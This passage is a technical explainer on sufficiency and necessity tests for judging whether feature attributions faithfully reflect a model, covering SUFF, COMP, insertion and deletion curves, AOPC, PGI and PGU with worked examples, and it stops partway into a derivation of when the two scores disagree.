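# Sufficiency and Necessity as Two Tests of Faithful Feature Attributions

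## The two questions a faithfulness test can ask

A feature attribution explains one prediction by a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a number for how much it mattered. Different methods can give different numbers for the same prediction, so researchers need a way to check an attribution against the model. Two common checks involve removing parts of the input and running the model again.

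Suppose a film review reads, "The plot is a mess. I saw it on a Tuesday with my brother. The acting is dreadful." A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative gives "negative" a probability of 0.98 (the figures are illustrative), and an explanation highlights only "the plot is a mess". To test whether that phrase is enough for the prediction, we delete everything else. The probability of "negative" is still 0.95, so the phrase is enough. To test whether it is needed, we restore the rest of the review and delete only the phrase. The probability is still 0.94 because the model can rely on the criticism of the acting, so the phrase isn't needed. The same highlight therefore passes the first test and fails the second. An explanation that highlighted both criticisms would have passed both tests, because the remaining sentence gives the model no evidence that the review is negative.

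### The terms

An *attribution* is a list of importance values, one per feature, for a single prediction by a model. A *rationale*, written R, is a set of features singled out as important. Some models output a rationale directly. For other models, R is the k features with the highest values in an attribution. In the review, R is the phrase about the plot.

The *model score*, s, is the number that a test tracks as it adds or removes features. It is usually the probability of the class that the model predicted for the full input. That class stays fixed, so if the prediction flipped from "negative" for the full review to "positive" with probability 0.9 for the shortened one, s would be 0.1.

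A *removal method* is the rule for making a feature absent. A word can be deleted from text, but a removed part of an image has to be replaced with something. Fong and Vedaldi (2017) considered a constant colour, random noise and a blur in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. The replacement value is called the *baseline*.

The *sufficiency test* removes everything except the rationale and checks whether the score stays about the same, while the *necessity test* removes only the rationale and checks whether the score falls.

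Sufficiency and necessity both test *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation accurately reflects how the model behaves on a given input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use a stronger definition that refers to the model's "true reasoning process", but a removal test yields only scores, and any claim about reasoning is an inference from them. They separate faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation that sounds right but does not describe what the model did. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it because the highlighted punctuation would warn them off bad predictions, but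 every highlight would misrepresent how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a faithfulness test, because anyone who could tell by eye whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model.

Measurements also show the gap between the two properties. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, compared several ways of scoring words in film reviews. Attention weights, which a network uses to pool information from its words, agreed best with the passages that human annotators had marked. They scored 0.417 on a precision-recall measure, against 0.280 for LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. But deleting LIME's top words lowered the model's score more, by 0.187 averaged over several highlight lengths, against 0.129 for attention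 and 0.058 for words picked at random.

### Yes-or-no words, graded scores

In ordinary speech and in logic, sufficiency and necessity are all-or-nothing. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) defines both plainly for formal debates, in which arguments attack and defend one another. A set of accepted arguments is sufficient for another argument if it guarantees that argument's acceptance, whatever the status of the rest. An argument is necessary for another if the other can't be accepted without it. One of the paper's worked examples has the same structure as the film review, with two arguments that are each sufficient for a third, neither of which is necessary.

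A removal test does not guarantee sufficiency in the logical sense, because the logical definition covers every way of filling in the remaining text and the test usually tries only one. The model gives the phrase about the plot a score of 0.95 when the rest of the review is blank, but this doesn't show what it would do if the review continued "but I loved every minute".

The test also gives necessity as a number, whereas in logic a condition is either necessary or not. In logic, "x is necessary for y" can be defined as x holding whenever y holds or, equivalently, as y failing whenever x fails. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) explains that these definitions are no longer equivalent when they are expressed as probabilities. Suppose there are four versions of the review, one with both damning phrases, one with only the plot phrase, one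 with only the acting phrase and one with neither, and the model calls all but the last negative. Two of the three negative versions contain the plot phrase, so its necessity is 2/3 under the first definition. One of the two versions without the phrase is not called negative, so its necessity is 1/2 under the second. The necessity test as defined above gives roughly zero, because it uses only the version in which the plot phrase alone is removed, and the model still calls that version negative.

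Watson and colleagues base their measure on the first reading, and compare sufficiency to a classifier's precision and necessity to its recall. Removal tests are closer to a causal version that they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which is the probability that y would not have occurred without x, given that both did occur. A figure for "necessity" means little unless the reader knows which of these quantities it is.

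*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) turns graded scores back into a yes-or-no verdict by setting a tolerance. To test sufficiency, it holds the features in R at their actual values, draws the others at random from a chosen reference distribution, and averages the model's output. R is sufficient if that average is within the tolerance of the original prediction. To test necessity, it holds the other features fixed and draws those in R at random. R is necessary if the average is within the tolerance of the model's average output when every feature is random. This is stricter than the graded necessity test, which counts a fall from 0.98 to 0.70 in a rationale's favour. Here the prediction has to fall to about the level it would have with no information about the input.

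Both verdicts and graded scores depend on the removal method. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, point out that every way of removing evidence from an image also adds some. For example, if a region is painted green, the classifier may treat it as grass, which could raise the probability of "giraffe".

### How the pair entered the field

Both tests had precedents. Dabkowski and Gal describe earlier work that removed patches from an image for as long as the class score stayed high, which is a search for a sufficient region, and Fong and Vedaldi describe work that greyed out segments until the classifier made a mistake. In 2017 Fong and Vedaldi presented the two tests together as games played against an image classifier. The goal of the "deletion game" is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse, while the goal of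 the "preservation game" is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high when the rest of the image is removed. In both games, a program adjusts a mask over the image step by step to improve the result.

These games produce explanations, whereas a faithfulness test grades an explanation that already exists. But a game is easy to adapt into a test, and the same paper briefly does so. A competing method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck. To test whether the bumper was necessary, Fong and Vedaldi obscured a box around it. The model's score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper failed the test.

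Working in parallel, Dabkowski and Gal defined the *smallest sufficient region*, which alone allows a confident classification, and the *smallest destroying region*, whose removal prevents one. In their example, a photograph of seals, the smallest sufficient region is a scrap containing part of one seal's face and its whiskers. The classifier is over 90% confident on this scrap, though a person would struggle to recognise it. The smallest destroying region is much larger because it has to cover all the evidence for seals. They trained a network to produce a single region that did well on both criteria, but the score they proposed for comparing methods measures only sufficiency. They crop the image to the tightest rectangle around the highlighted region, then measure how small the crop is and how confident the classifier remains.

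The destroying region is sometimes smaller than the preserving one. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) used both games and found that deletion generally gave sparser explanations, because removing the evidence for a class took fewer pixels than preserving it. In the seals photograph the destroying region was the larger one, so neither result should be taken as a rule about images. By the time of *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, researchers were also using the games as metrics. They ran them on finished explanations (2,700 in that work) and summarised how the score changed as regions were removed or kept.

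For text, sufficiency and necessity first appeared together as a condition on training. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), by Yu and colleagues, concerns systems in which one network, the generator, selects a few words and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. Sufficiency alone does not ensure that the selected words explain the label. If the generator can already guess the label, it could select the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one, and the second network would learn to predict the label from the word's position. The selected word would then be perfectly sufficient but explain nothing. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, *comprehensiveness*, which says that the words left out must predict the label markedly worse than the words selected. They enforced it with a third network trained to predict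 the label from the leftover words, while the generator is trained to make it fail. When the generator signals the label by position, the leftover words still contain all the real evidence, so the third network succeeds and the selection fails the comprehensiveness requirement.

DeYoung and colleagues adopted both names and turned the conditions into measures that can be computed for a trained model. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the rationale is removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the rationale is kept. They applied these measures to seven text datasets. They called how to measure faithfulness an open question and preferred the term "results board" to "leaderboard".

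Jacovi and Goldberg, surveying the field soon afterwards, placed the two scores in a family of *erasure* tests. Some researchers had erased the words an explanation ranked highest and expected the decision to change, while others had erased the lowest-ranked words and expected it to hold. Jacovi and Goldberg describe comprehensiveness and sufficiency as "a formal generalization of erasure", and trace the whole family to what they call the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently of the rest. They report this assumption without endorsing it, rightly, because it fails for the film review, where the plot phrase's contribution depends on whether the acting phrase is also present. They also argue that no method can be judged strictly faithful, since some counterexample will always turn up, and that the field should measure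 degrees of faithfulness instead. Graded scores are a step towards that.

### Names that clash

"Comprehensiveness" is a necessity test, although its name sounds similar to sufficiency. A comprehensive rationale contains all the evidence, so removing the rationale leaves the model with none. The plot phrase is not comprehensive because it leaves out the evidence about the acting. Even Fong and Vedaldi mix the two terms, calling a dog's face and the upper half of a truck "minimally sufficient parts" although they found those regions with the deletion game, which tests necessity.

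Other terms are worse because different authors use them for different quantities. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the formulas behind such terms and found the same term used for several quantities and several terms used for the same quantity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, added soundness and completeness, which are easy to confuse with necessity and sufficiency. If both damning phrases are equally informative, a highlight on the plot phrase alone is fully sound but half complete.

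| Term | Where | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | DeYoung and colleagues | Fall in the model score when the rationale goes (a necessity test) |
| Completeness | Li and colleagues | Share of the model's predictive information that the attributed features cover |
| Completeness | Subhash and colleagues | Absence of both missed features and wrongly included ones |
| Soundness | Li and colleagues | Share of the attribution that falls on features the model really uses |
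| Fidelity | Subhash and colleagues | Another word for faithfulness |
| Fidelity | Jacovi and Goldberg | How well an explanation that is itself a model reproduces the original model's decisions |
| Abductive explanation, sufficient reason | Logic-based work, as listed in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* | A minimal set of features that settles the prediction whatever the others are |
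| Contrastive explanation, necessary reason | The same | A minimal set of features whose alteration changes the prediction |

Researchers disagree even about what a bad score means. Subhash and colleagues equate comprehensiveness with "no false positives", meaning that the explanation includes nothing unimportant, and sufficiency with "no false negatives", meaning that it misses nothing important. The film review is a counterexample. The highlighted phrase is damning, so it is not a false positive, but the explanation misses the remark about the acting, which is a false negative. On their reading, the phrase should do well on comprehensiveness and badly on sufficiency, but it does the opposite. Their reading makes more sense when the rationale has a fixed length, because an irrelevant word then takes the place of a useful one, and removing the rationale lowers the model's score less. But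 a low comprehensiveness score can come from irrelevant words in the rationale or from evidence outside it, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

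## How sufficiency and necessity scores are computed

Every sufficiency or necessity score comes from altering an input's features and comparing the model's new output with the original one. The metrics differ in how they alter the features and how they turn the resulting outputs into one number.

One small example illustrates all of these scores. A model reads an input of four tokens (words or pieces of words). With all four removed, the model score is 0.1. The tokens add 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, so the full input scores 0.9. Contributions in real models rarely add up so neatly, but this simplification lets us do every calculation by hand. The explanation being tested correctly ranks the tokens from largest contribution to smallest.

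In a partial input, some features have baseline values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zeros, the population average and a sample from the training data among the common baselines. Below, s(x) is the score for the full input, s(R) the score when only the rationale remains, and s(x∖R) the score when only the rationale is missing.

### SUFF and COMP

Computing the two scores that DeYoung and colleagues defined for text takes only two extra runs of the model, one on the rationale alone and one on the text with the rationale removed.

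SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(R)

COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x∖R)

Let R be the top two tokens in the example. They score 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.7 on their own, so SUFF is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The other two tokens score 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.3 on their own, so COMP is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

Both formulas measure a loss, but a small loss is good for SUFF and a large loss is good for COMP, so the scores are easy to misread. For the film review with only the plot phrase highlighted, SUFF is 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03, which is excellent, and COMP is 0.98 − 0.94 = 0.04, which is poor.

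Either score can also be negative. COMP is negative when removing the rationale makes the model more confident, which counts against the explanation. SUFF is negative when the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text, because the deleted words were lowering its confidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, DeYoung and colleagues measured an average SUFF of −0.154 for LIME.

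The formulas take a rationale, but many explanation methods produce an attribution, so someone has to decide how many tokens to take from the top. DeYoung and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to set k to the average length of the rationales that human annotators marked in the same dataset. The other is to compute the scores at several lengths and average them. They use the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Percentages suit the benchmark better than fixed counts because its documents average 16 tokens in one dataset and 4,761 in another. The averaged form of COMP is:

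average COMP = (1/6) × Σ [s(x) − s(x∖Rₖ)], for k = 0 to 5

Here R₁ to R₅ are the five rationales in order of length and R₀ is an empty one. Removing an empty rationale leaves the score unchanged, so the R₀ term is zero and the result is five-sixths of the mean drop over the five rationales. If removing them lowered the score by 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.55, the formula would give 0.2 rather than the mean of 0.24. DeYoung and colleagues say that the averaged SUFF is analogous. If that is taken literally, its R₀ term is the drop in score when the whole text is removed. That term is the same for every explanation of a given prediction, so it can't change which explanation does better.

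DeYoung and colleagues call both averages AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve". A high AOPC is good for comprehensiveness and bad for sufficiency. They also report both scores for randomly ordered tokens as a baseline, because the size of the scores depends on the model. On film reviews, random orderings had an average SUFF of 0.330, compared with 0.093 for LIME, 0.097 for attention and 0.112 for gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word.

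They compute neither score for systems in which one network extracts some words and another predicts from those words alone, because they treat the extracted words as a faithful rationale by construction.

### Deletion and insertion curves

SUFF and COMP each look at a rationale of one length, or at a few lengths. The deletion and insertion curves cover every length. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced them for image classifiers alongside an explanation method that estimates the importance of each pixel by hiding random parts of the image. The deletion curve works as follows:

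1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Run the model on the full image and record the probability of the predicted class.
3. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, run the model again and record the new probability for the same class.
4. Continue down the ranking until no original pixels remain.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

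If the top-ranked pixels are necessary, the probability drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. In the four-token example, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.1. Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis, so we multiply the average of the probabilities at its two ends by 0.25. Adding the results gives 0.175 + 0.1 + 0.05625 + 0.03125 = 0.3625.

The insertion curve starts from an input with all features removed and restores them one at a time, most important first. If the top-ranked features are sufficient, the probability rises early and the area under the curve is large. In the example, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.85, and 0.9, which give an area of 0.6375. Reversing the ranking of the four tokens would swap the two scores, giving 0.3625 for insertion and 0.6375 for deletion. Random orderings would average 0.5 on both.

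SUFF and COMP are the gaps between these curves and the full score of 0.9. After the top two tokens, the insertion curve is at 0.7, so their SUFF is 0.2, and the deletion curve is at 0.3, so their COMP is 0.6.

Petsiuk and colleagues removed pixels differently for each curve. For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpened it region by region. They chose blurring because, on a plain canvas, the outline of the restored pixels can mislead the classifier, which may label an oval region a balloon. Blurring hides most of the detail without creating sharp edges. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value, because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The two RISE curves therefore use different baselines, which affects any comparison between them.

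*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that insertion and deletion curves usually run over all the pixels, but that some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them. Areas under the curves from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### MoRF, LeRF and AOPC

The deletion curve had a precedent under another name. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted a measure of the quality of heatmaps that did not depend on human taste. They divided the image into regions, ordered the regions by heatmap value and destroyed them one after another, a process that they called "most relevant first", or MoRF. If x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image and rₖ is the region in position k, then each step applies a removal function g to the result of the step before:

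x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ)

They summarised the curve by the average fall in the score, which is the original AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × ⟨ Σ [s(x⁽⁰⁾) − s(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩, for k = 0 to L

L is the number of removal steps, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images in the dataset. A larger AOPC is better. In the four-token example, the falls are 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.8, which add up to 2.55, so AOPC is 2.55 / 5 = 0.51. This equals the full score of 0.9 minus 0.39, the average of the five readings on the deletion curve. A deletion curve that drops early therefore gives both a small deletion area and a large AOPC.

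In the experiments, each region was a 9-by-9-pixel square, and g replaced every pixel in it with a random colour from a uniform distribution. Samek and colleagues chose noise because they counted a region as relevant only if replacing its contents in arbitrary ways lowered the score. They repeated the process ten times for each image to average out the randomness. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared about the order of the most relevant regions, not the order of the background. Running two configurations on 5,040 images took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

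Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, a method that passes the model's output backwards through the network and divides it among the pixels, had the highest AOPC on all three of their image collections. Several of the team had helped invent the method. They argue that the test did not favour it, because removing regions is unrelated to the rule the method uses to divide the output.

In an appendix, Samek and colleagues also removed regions in the reverse order, "least relevant first" (LeRF). With a good heatmap, the score should stay near its original value until the important regions are removed near the end, so a larger area under the LeRF curve is better. They used the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves mainly to choose among removal functions, since a good one should destroy the evidence in relevant regions and leave the rest of the image readable.

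### Why LeRF is a sufficiency test

LeRF removes features, so it looks like a relative of deletion. In fact it is the insertion curve read backwards. To see why, number the features from 1 to n in order of importance. After k steps of insertion, features 1 to k are present and the rest have baseline values. After n − k steps of LeRF, the n − k least important features have baseline values, which again leaves features 1 to k present. If both procedures use the same baseline values, the model receives the same input in both cases and must give the same score:

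LeRF after n − k steps = insertion after k steps

In the example, the LeRF scores are 0.9, 0.85, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. These are the five insertion scores in reverse order, so the area is again 0.6375. By the same reasoning, MoRF and deletion are the same curve. In *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) ran only MoRF and LeRF because each can be converted into one of the RISE metrics. They removed one pixel per step from images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a full curve took about 50,000 runs of the model.

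A LeRF curve is the reverse of an insertion curve only if both use the same baseline and both run to the end. For example, a LeRF curve made with random noise is not the reverse of an insertion curve that starts from a blur. If both curves stop after 15.7% of the image, the LeRF curve shows how well the model performs without the least important pixels, while the insertion curve shows how well it performs with only the most important ones. After one step in the four-token example, the LeRF score is 0.85 and the insertion score is 0.5. Both scores measure sufficiency, but the LeRF score is for a rationale of three tokens and the insertion score is for a rationale of one.

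### Prediction gaps for tables

A model that reads rows of a table usually needs a value in every column, so an evaluator can't just delete a feature. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explanations of tabular models, use a pair of scores that disturb features without removing them. The *prediction gap on important feature perturbation* (PGI) is the average change in the prediction when the evaluator perturbs the top k features. The *prediction gap on unimportant feature perturbation* (PGU) is the average change when the evaluator perturbs the others. Written out:

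PGI = E |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ is x with the top k features perturbed

PGU = E |s(x) − s(x′)|, where x′ is x with all the other features perturbed

E is the average over many random perturbations. A good explanation has a high PGI and a low PGU. PGI tests necessity, and PGU tests sufficiency because it leaves the important features intact and checks whether the prediction holds. The perturbation is often Gaussian noise, which *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) adds independently to each chosen feature. According to the same paper, PGI can refer to one set of important features or, as in OpenXAI, to an average over many sets.

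Unlike COMP and SUFF, the pair uses noise and takes absolute values, so a rise in the score counts as much as a fall. In Fong and Vedaldi's truck example, covering the bumper raised the score by 0.133. COMP for the bumper would therefore be −0.133, a clear failure, while the prediction gap would be 0.133 and count in the bumper's favour.

The result also depends on the amount of noise. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) illustrates this with a model of two features that outputs 1 whenever the first feature is above zero and ignores the second. For the point (2, 2), the correct explanation ranks the first feature highest. The wrong explanation, which ranks the second feature highest, has a PGI of exactly zero because changing that feature never changes the output. If the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, the first feature falls below zero about three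 times in 100,000, so the correct explanation's PGI is only about 0.00003. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 0.16. The paper objects that choosing a suitable standard deviation requires knowing the correct explanation in advance, and reports that PGI remained unstable even when the standard deviation was large. The paper promotes a rival metric, but the calculation for small standard deviations holds regardless.

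OpenXAI's results also show that a less accurate explanation can score better on both PGI and PGU. Agarwal and colleagues checked explanations of logistic regression, a linear classifier whose important features are known. On a dataset of personal records for predicting income, LIME's top features overlapped with the true ones by 92%, while three gradient-based methods reached almost 100%. Yet LIME had a very slightly better PGI (0.126 against 0.124) and PGU (0.063 against 0.065).

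PGI and PGU are also used on data other than tables. *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP* (2024) applies them to a model that recognises activities from the positions of points on the body. For text, *In-Context Explainers* (2023) deletes words instead of adding noise. This gives the same altered inputs as COMP and SUFF, so the only remaining difference is that PGI and PGU take the absolute value. For the top two tokens of the example, the text version of PGI is 0.6 and that of PGU is 0.2.

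### The two families

Every score in the list is computed by either keeping the highlighted features or removing them. For the curves, "top features" means a set that grows or shrinks at each step.

| Metric | Family | What is kept | What is removed | Better direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUFF | Sufficiency | Rationale | Everything else | Lower |
| Insertion (area under curve) | Sufficiency | Top features, a growing set | Everything else | Higher |
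| LeRF (area under curve) | Sufficiency | Top features, a shrinking set | Least relevant features | Higher |
| PGU | Sufficiency | Top k features | Nothing; the other features are perturbed | Lower |
| COMP | Necessity | Everything else | Rationale | Higher |
| Deletion (area under curve) | Necessity | Everything else | Top features, a growing set | Lower |
| MoRF (area under curve) | Necessity | Everything else | Top features, a growing set | Lower |
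| AOPC, as Samek and colleagues define it | Necessity | Everything else | Top features, a growing set | Higher |
| PGI | Necessity | Everything else | Nothing; the top k features are perturbed | Higher |

Whether higher or lower scores are better does not indicate which family a metric belongs to. Lower is better for both SUFF and deletion, though they belong to different families, and higher is better for AOPC, which is closely related to deletion.

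### What the scores ignore

An attribution gives each feature a number, but the curves use those numbers only to rank the features. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, demonstrate this with a heatmap for a classifier of bird photographs. They multiplied its values by a constant and passed them through a softmax, a function that preserves the order but can exaggerate the differences. By varying the constant, they produced four maps, some highlighting a broad area and others a small spot, and all four had identical insertion and deletion scores.

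The same thing happens with the four tokens. One attribution gives them their true contributions, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. Another gives them 0.28, 0.27, 0.26 and 0.01. Anyone reading the second would conclude that the first three tokens matter about equally, although the first contributes more than twice as much as the third. Both attributions rank the tokens in the same order, so every metric in the table gives both the same score.

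SUFF and COMP at a single length use even less information, because they depend only on which features are in the rationale. If an explanation ranked the top two tokens in the wrong order, SUFF and COMP for the pair would stay at 0.2 and 0.6, but the insertion area would fall from 0.6375 to 0.5875.

Using only the order is practical because explanation methods produce values on very different scales. A gradient and a LIME weight, for example, have no common unit, but their rankings can be compared. However, a good insertion or deletion score therefore doesn't support a claim such as "this word mattered twice as much as that one", even though readers can easily draw that conclusion from a bar chart or heatmap.

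To test the attribution values themselves, Gomez and colleagues proposed *deletion correlation* and *insertion correlation*. These follow the same steps as the two curves, but correlate the change in score at each step with the attribution values. In the example, the true contributions have a deletion correlation of 1, while the misleading attribution has a deletion correlation of 0.72. Across eleven combinations of models and explanation methods, Gomez and colleagues found deletion correlations from 0.10 to 0.57 and insertion correlations from −0.12 to 0.04. They do not call this a failure, because the methods were not designed to produce calibrated values. Still, when the insertion correlation is near zero, the brightness of a region is almost no help in predicting how much the score will rise when the region appears.

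Gomez and colleagues also defined *sparsity*, which measures how tightly a heatmap focuses on a few places. It is the map's maximum value divided by its mean, after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1. Because sparsity is computed from the heatmap alone, without the model, it can't test faithfulness. They present it as a complement to the other metrics and leave open whether users benefit from sparse or well-calibrated maps.

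Another way to test the values is *infidelity*, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses alongside SUFF and COMP. It uses the attribution to predict how the score will change under random perturbations, and averages the squared error of the predictions. When only the first token is removed, the misleading attribution predicts a fall of 0.28, but the score actually falls by 0.4, so the squared error is 0.0144. The true contributions give no error. Infidelity is neither a sufficiency nor a necessity score, because its perturbations don't have to separate the important features from the rest.

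### Which metrics are in current use

Researchers still use tests from both families but have had to adapt them to models that generate text. A model that answers questions about an image produces a whole sentence, so an evaluator can't track the probability of a single predicted class, as they would with a classifier. In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) run a deletion test on such models, a kind of test they describe as well established for classification. They rank the pixels with a heatmap and replace the top 0% to 90%, in steps of 10%, with the dataset's average pixel value. They then use a normalized form of perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under the model.

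PGI was still fairly standard for tabular data in 2025, when *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* compared its new metric with it.

Highlighting words in text is still an active research subject in the era of large language models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes two frameworks for evaluating highlighted words, published in 2025 and 2026, and Sun argues that no single metric is enough across all tasks. SUFF and COMP also keep their original definitions in recent work. Shanklin and colleagues restate both formulas as they stood in 2019 and use them as leading examples of faithfulness metrics that can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

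## When the two scores agree and when they rank explanations in opposite orders

When SUFF and COMP use the same removal method, elementary algebra connects them and gives the exact condition under which they rank two rationales in opposite orders. Rᶜ, the complement of R, is the set of features outside the rationale, so s(Rᶜ) means the same as s(x∖R). The score with every feature removed is s(∅).

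### The complement identity and the interaction term

Keeping only the rationale means removing everything outside it. The sufficiency test on R and the necessity test on Rᶜ therefore give the model the same input:

SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(R) = COMP(Rᶜ)

In the four-token example, the top two tokens have a SUFF of 0.2. Removing the bottom two leaves the top two, which score 0.7, so the bottom two have a COMP of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) state in *Normalized AOPC* that the same relation holds for averages over every rationale length, where SUFF equals COMP with the order of the features reversed. They point out that the best SUFF any order can achieve therefore equals the worst COMP any order can achieve.

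To relate the SUFF and COMP of the same rationale, we add the two formulas:

SUFF(R) + COMP(R) = 2s(x) − s(R) − s(Rᶜ)

The right-hand side splits into a part that is the same for every rationale and a part that depends on R:

T = s(x) − s(∅)

J(R) = s(x) − s(R) − s(Rᶜ) + s(∅)

SUFF(R) + COMP(R) = T + J(R)

T is the total rise in the score from the empty input to the full one. The rationale alone raises the score by s(R) − s(∅), and the other features alone raise it by s(Rᶜ) − s(∅). Subtracting both rises from T leaves the *interaction term* J(R), the part of T that we can't split between the rationale and the other features.

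For the film review, suppose the model gives a blank text a score of 0.5. The plot phrase alone raises the score by 0.45, and the rest of the review alone raises it by 0.44. Together they raise it by only 0.48, so J is 0.48 − 0.45 − 0.44 = −0.41. J is negative because the evidence in the two parts is largely redundant.

J is positive when the two parts together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the review is "not good", and the score for "negative" is 0.9 for both words, 0.5 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "good" alone and 0.5 for a blank. Then J for the rationale "not" is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8, because "not" has no effect by itself but reverses the effect of "good".

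Statisticians have long measured interactions in a similar way. According to *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), if a variable interacts with no other, a model's output is the sum of one function of that variable and another function of the rest. The paper's test statistic measures the departure from such a sum. It describes a model's behaviour averaged over data, whereas J describes one input, one rationale and one baseline.

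### When the rankings must match

If the score is a sum of separate contributions, as it is for the four tokens, J is zero for every rationale and the identity reduces to COMP(R) = T − SUFF(R). Any rationale with a better SUFF then has a better COMP by the same amount. The two metrics therefore rank all rationales in the same order, whatever their lengths, so computing both gives no more information than computing one.

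The same is true of the curves. At each length, the insertion curve equals s(R) and the deletion curve equals s(Rᶜ), so their sum is s(x) + s(∅) − J(R). When J is always zero, the two areas add up to s(x) + s(∅) for any order of the features. That is why the areas for the four tokens added up to 1 for the correct ranking (0.6375 + 0.3625), the reversed ranking and the random average.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) proves a related result for linear models, with the logit, the raw number that a classifier converts into a probability, as the score. With a baseline of zero, the deletion area is smallest when features are removed in descending order of contribution, because the contribution of a feature removed earlier is missing from more steps. The attribution methods that produce this order, which include removing one feature at a time and recording the drop, are also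 optimal for insertion.

SUFF and COMP always agree when the model's score is additive, but they can also agree when it isn't, because the rankings match whenever J has the same value for all the rationales being compared. Consider a model with three features that outputs 1 if an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. The full input and any single feature score 1, while any pair and the empty input score 0. J for a single feature is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, and it is zero for every other rationale too. SUFF and COMP therefore agree perfectly, even though the effect of each feature depends entirely on the other two.

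*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses this odd-or-even model to prove, more generally, that no single number can represent unique, redundant and synergistic contributions together. Researchers nevertheless commonly read a positive interaction score as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. The same limit applies to J, which is also a single number. Its sign gives the net balance between a rationale and the rest, and a value near zero could mean that there is no interaction or that opposite interactions cancel.

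The rankings can match even when J varies, as they do in logistic regression. The model adds up its features' contributions and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve, so the features' effects on the probability aren't additive and J differs from one rationale to another. But a rationale with a larger total contribution always leaves a higher probability when we keep only its features and a lower one when we remove them. SUFF and COMP therefore can't rank two rationales in opposite orders.

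This guarantee holds for single rationales but not for whole curves. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for four features and approves anyone with at least 7 points, so that s is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. If we name each feature by its points, one explanation ranks the features 4, 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 3, 4, 2, 1.

| Order of features | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
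|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 3, 4, 2, 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

The order 3, 4, 2, 1 is better on insertion because it reaches 7 points after two features instead of three. The order 4, 1, 2, 3 is better on deletion because removing the 4-point feature makes the application fail, while removing the 3-point one doesn't. Each curve penalises a different mistake in these explanations. The correct order, in the last row, does at least as well as either of them on both curves.

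### The condition for a reversal

A *ranking reversal* occurs when one rationale is strictly better on SUFF and another is strictly better on COMP. Let A and B be two rationales for the same prediction. Writing the identity for each and subtracting makes T disappear:

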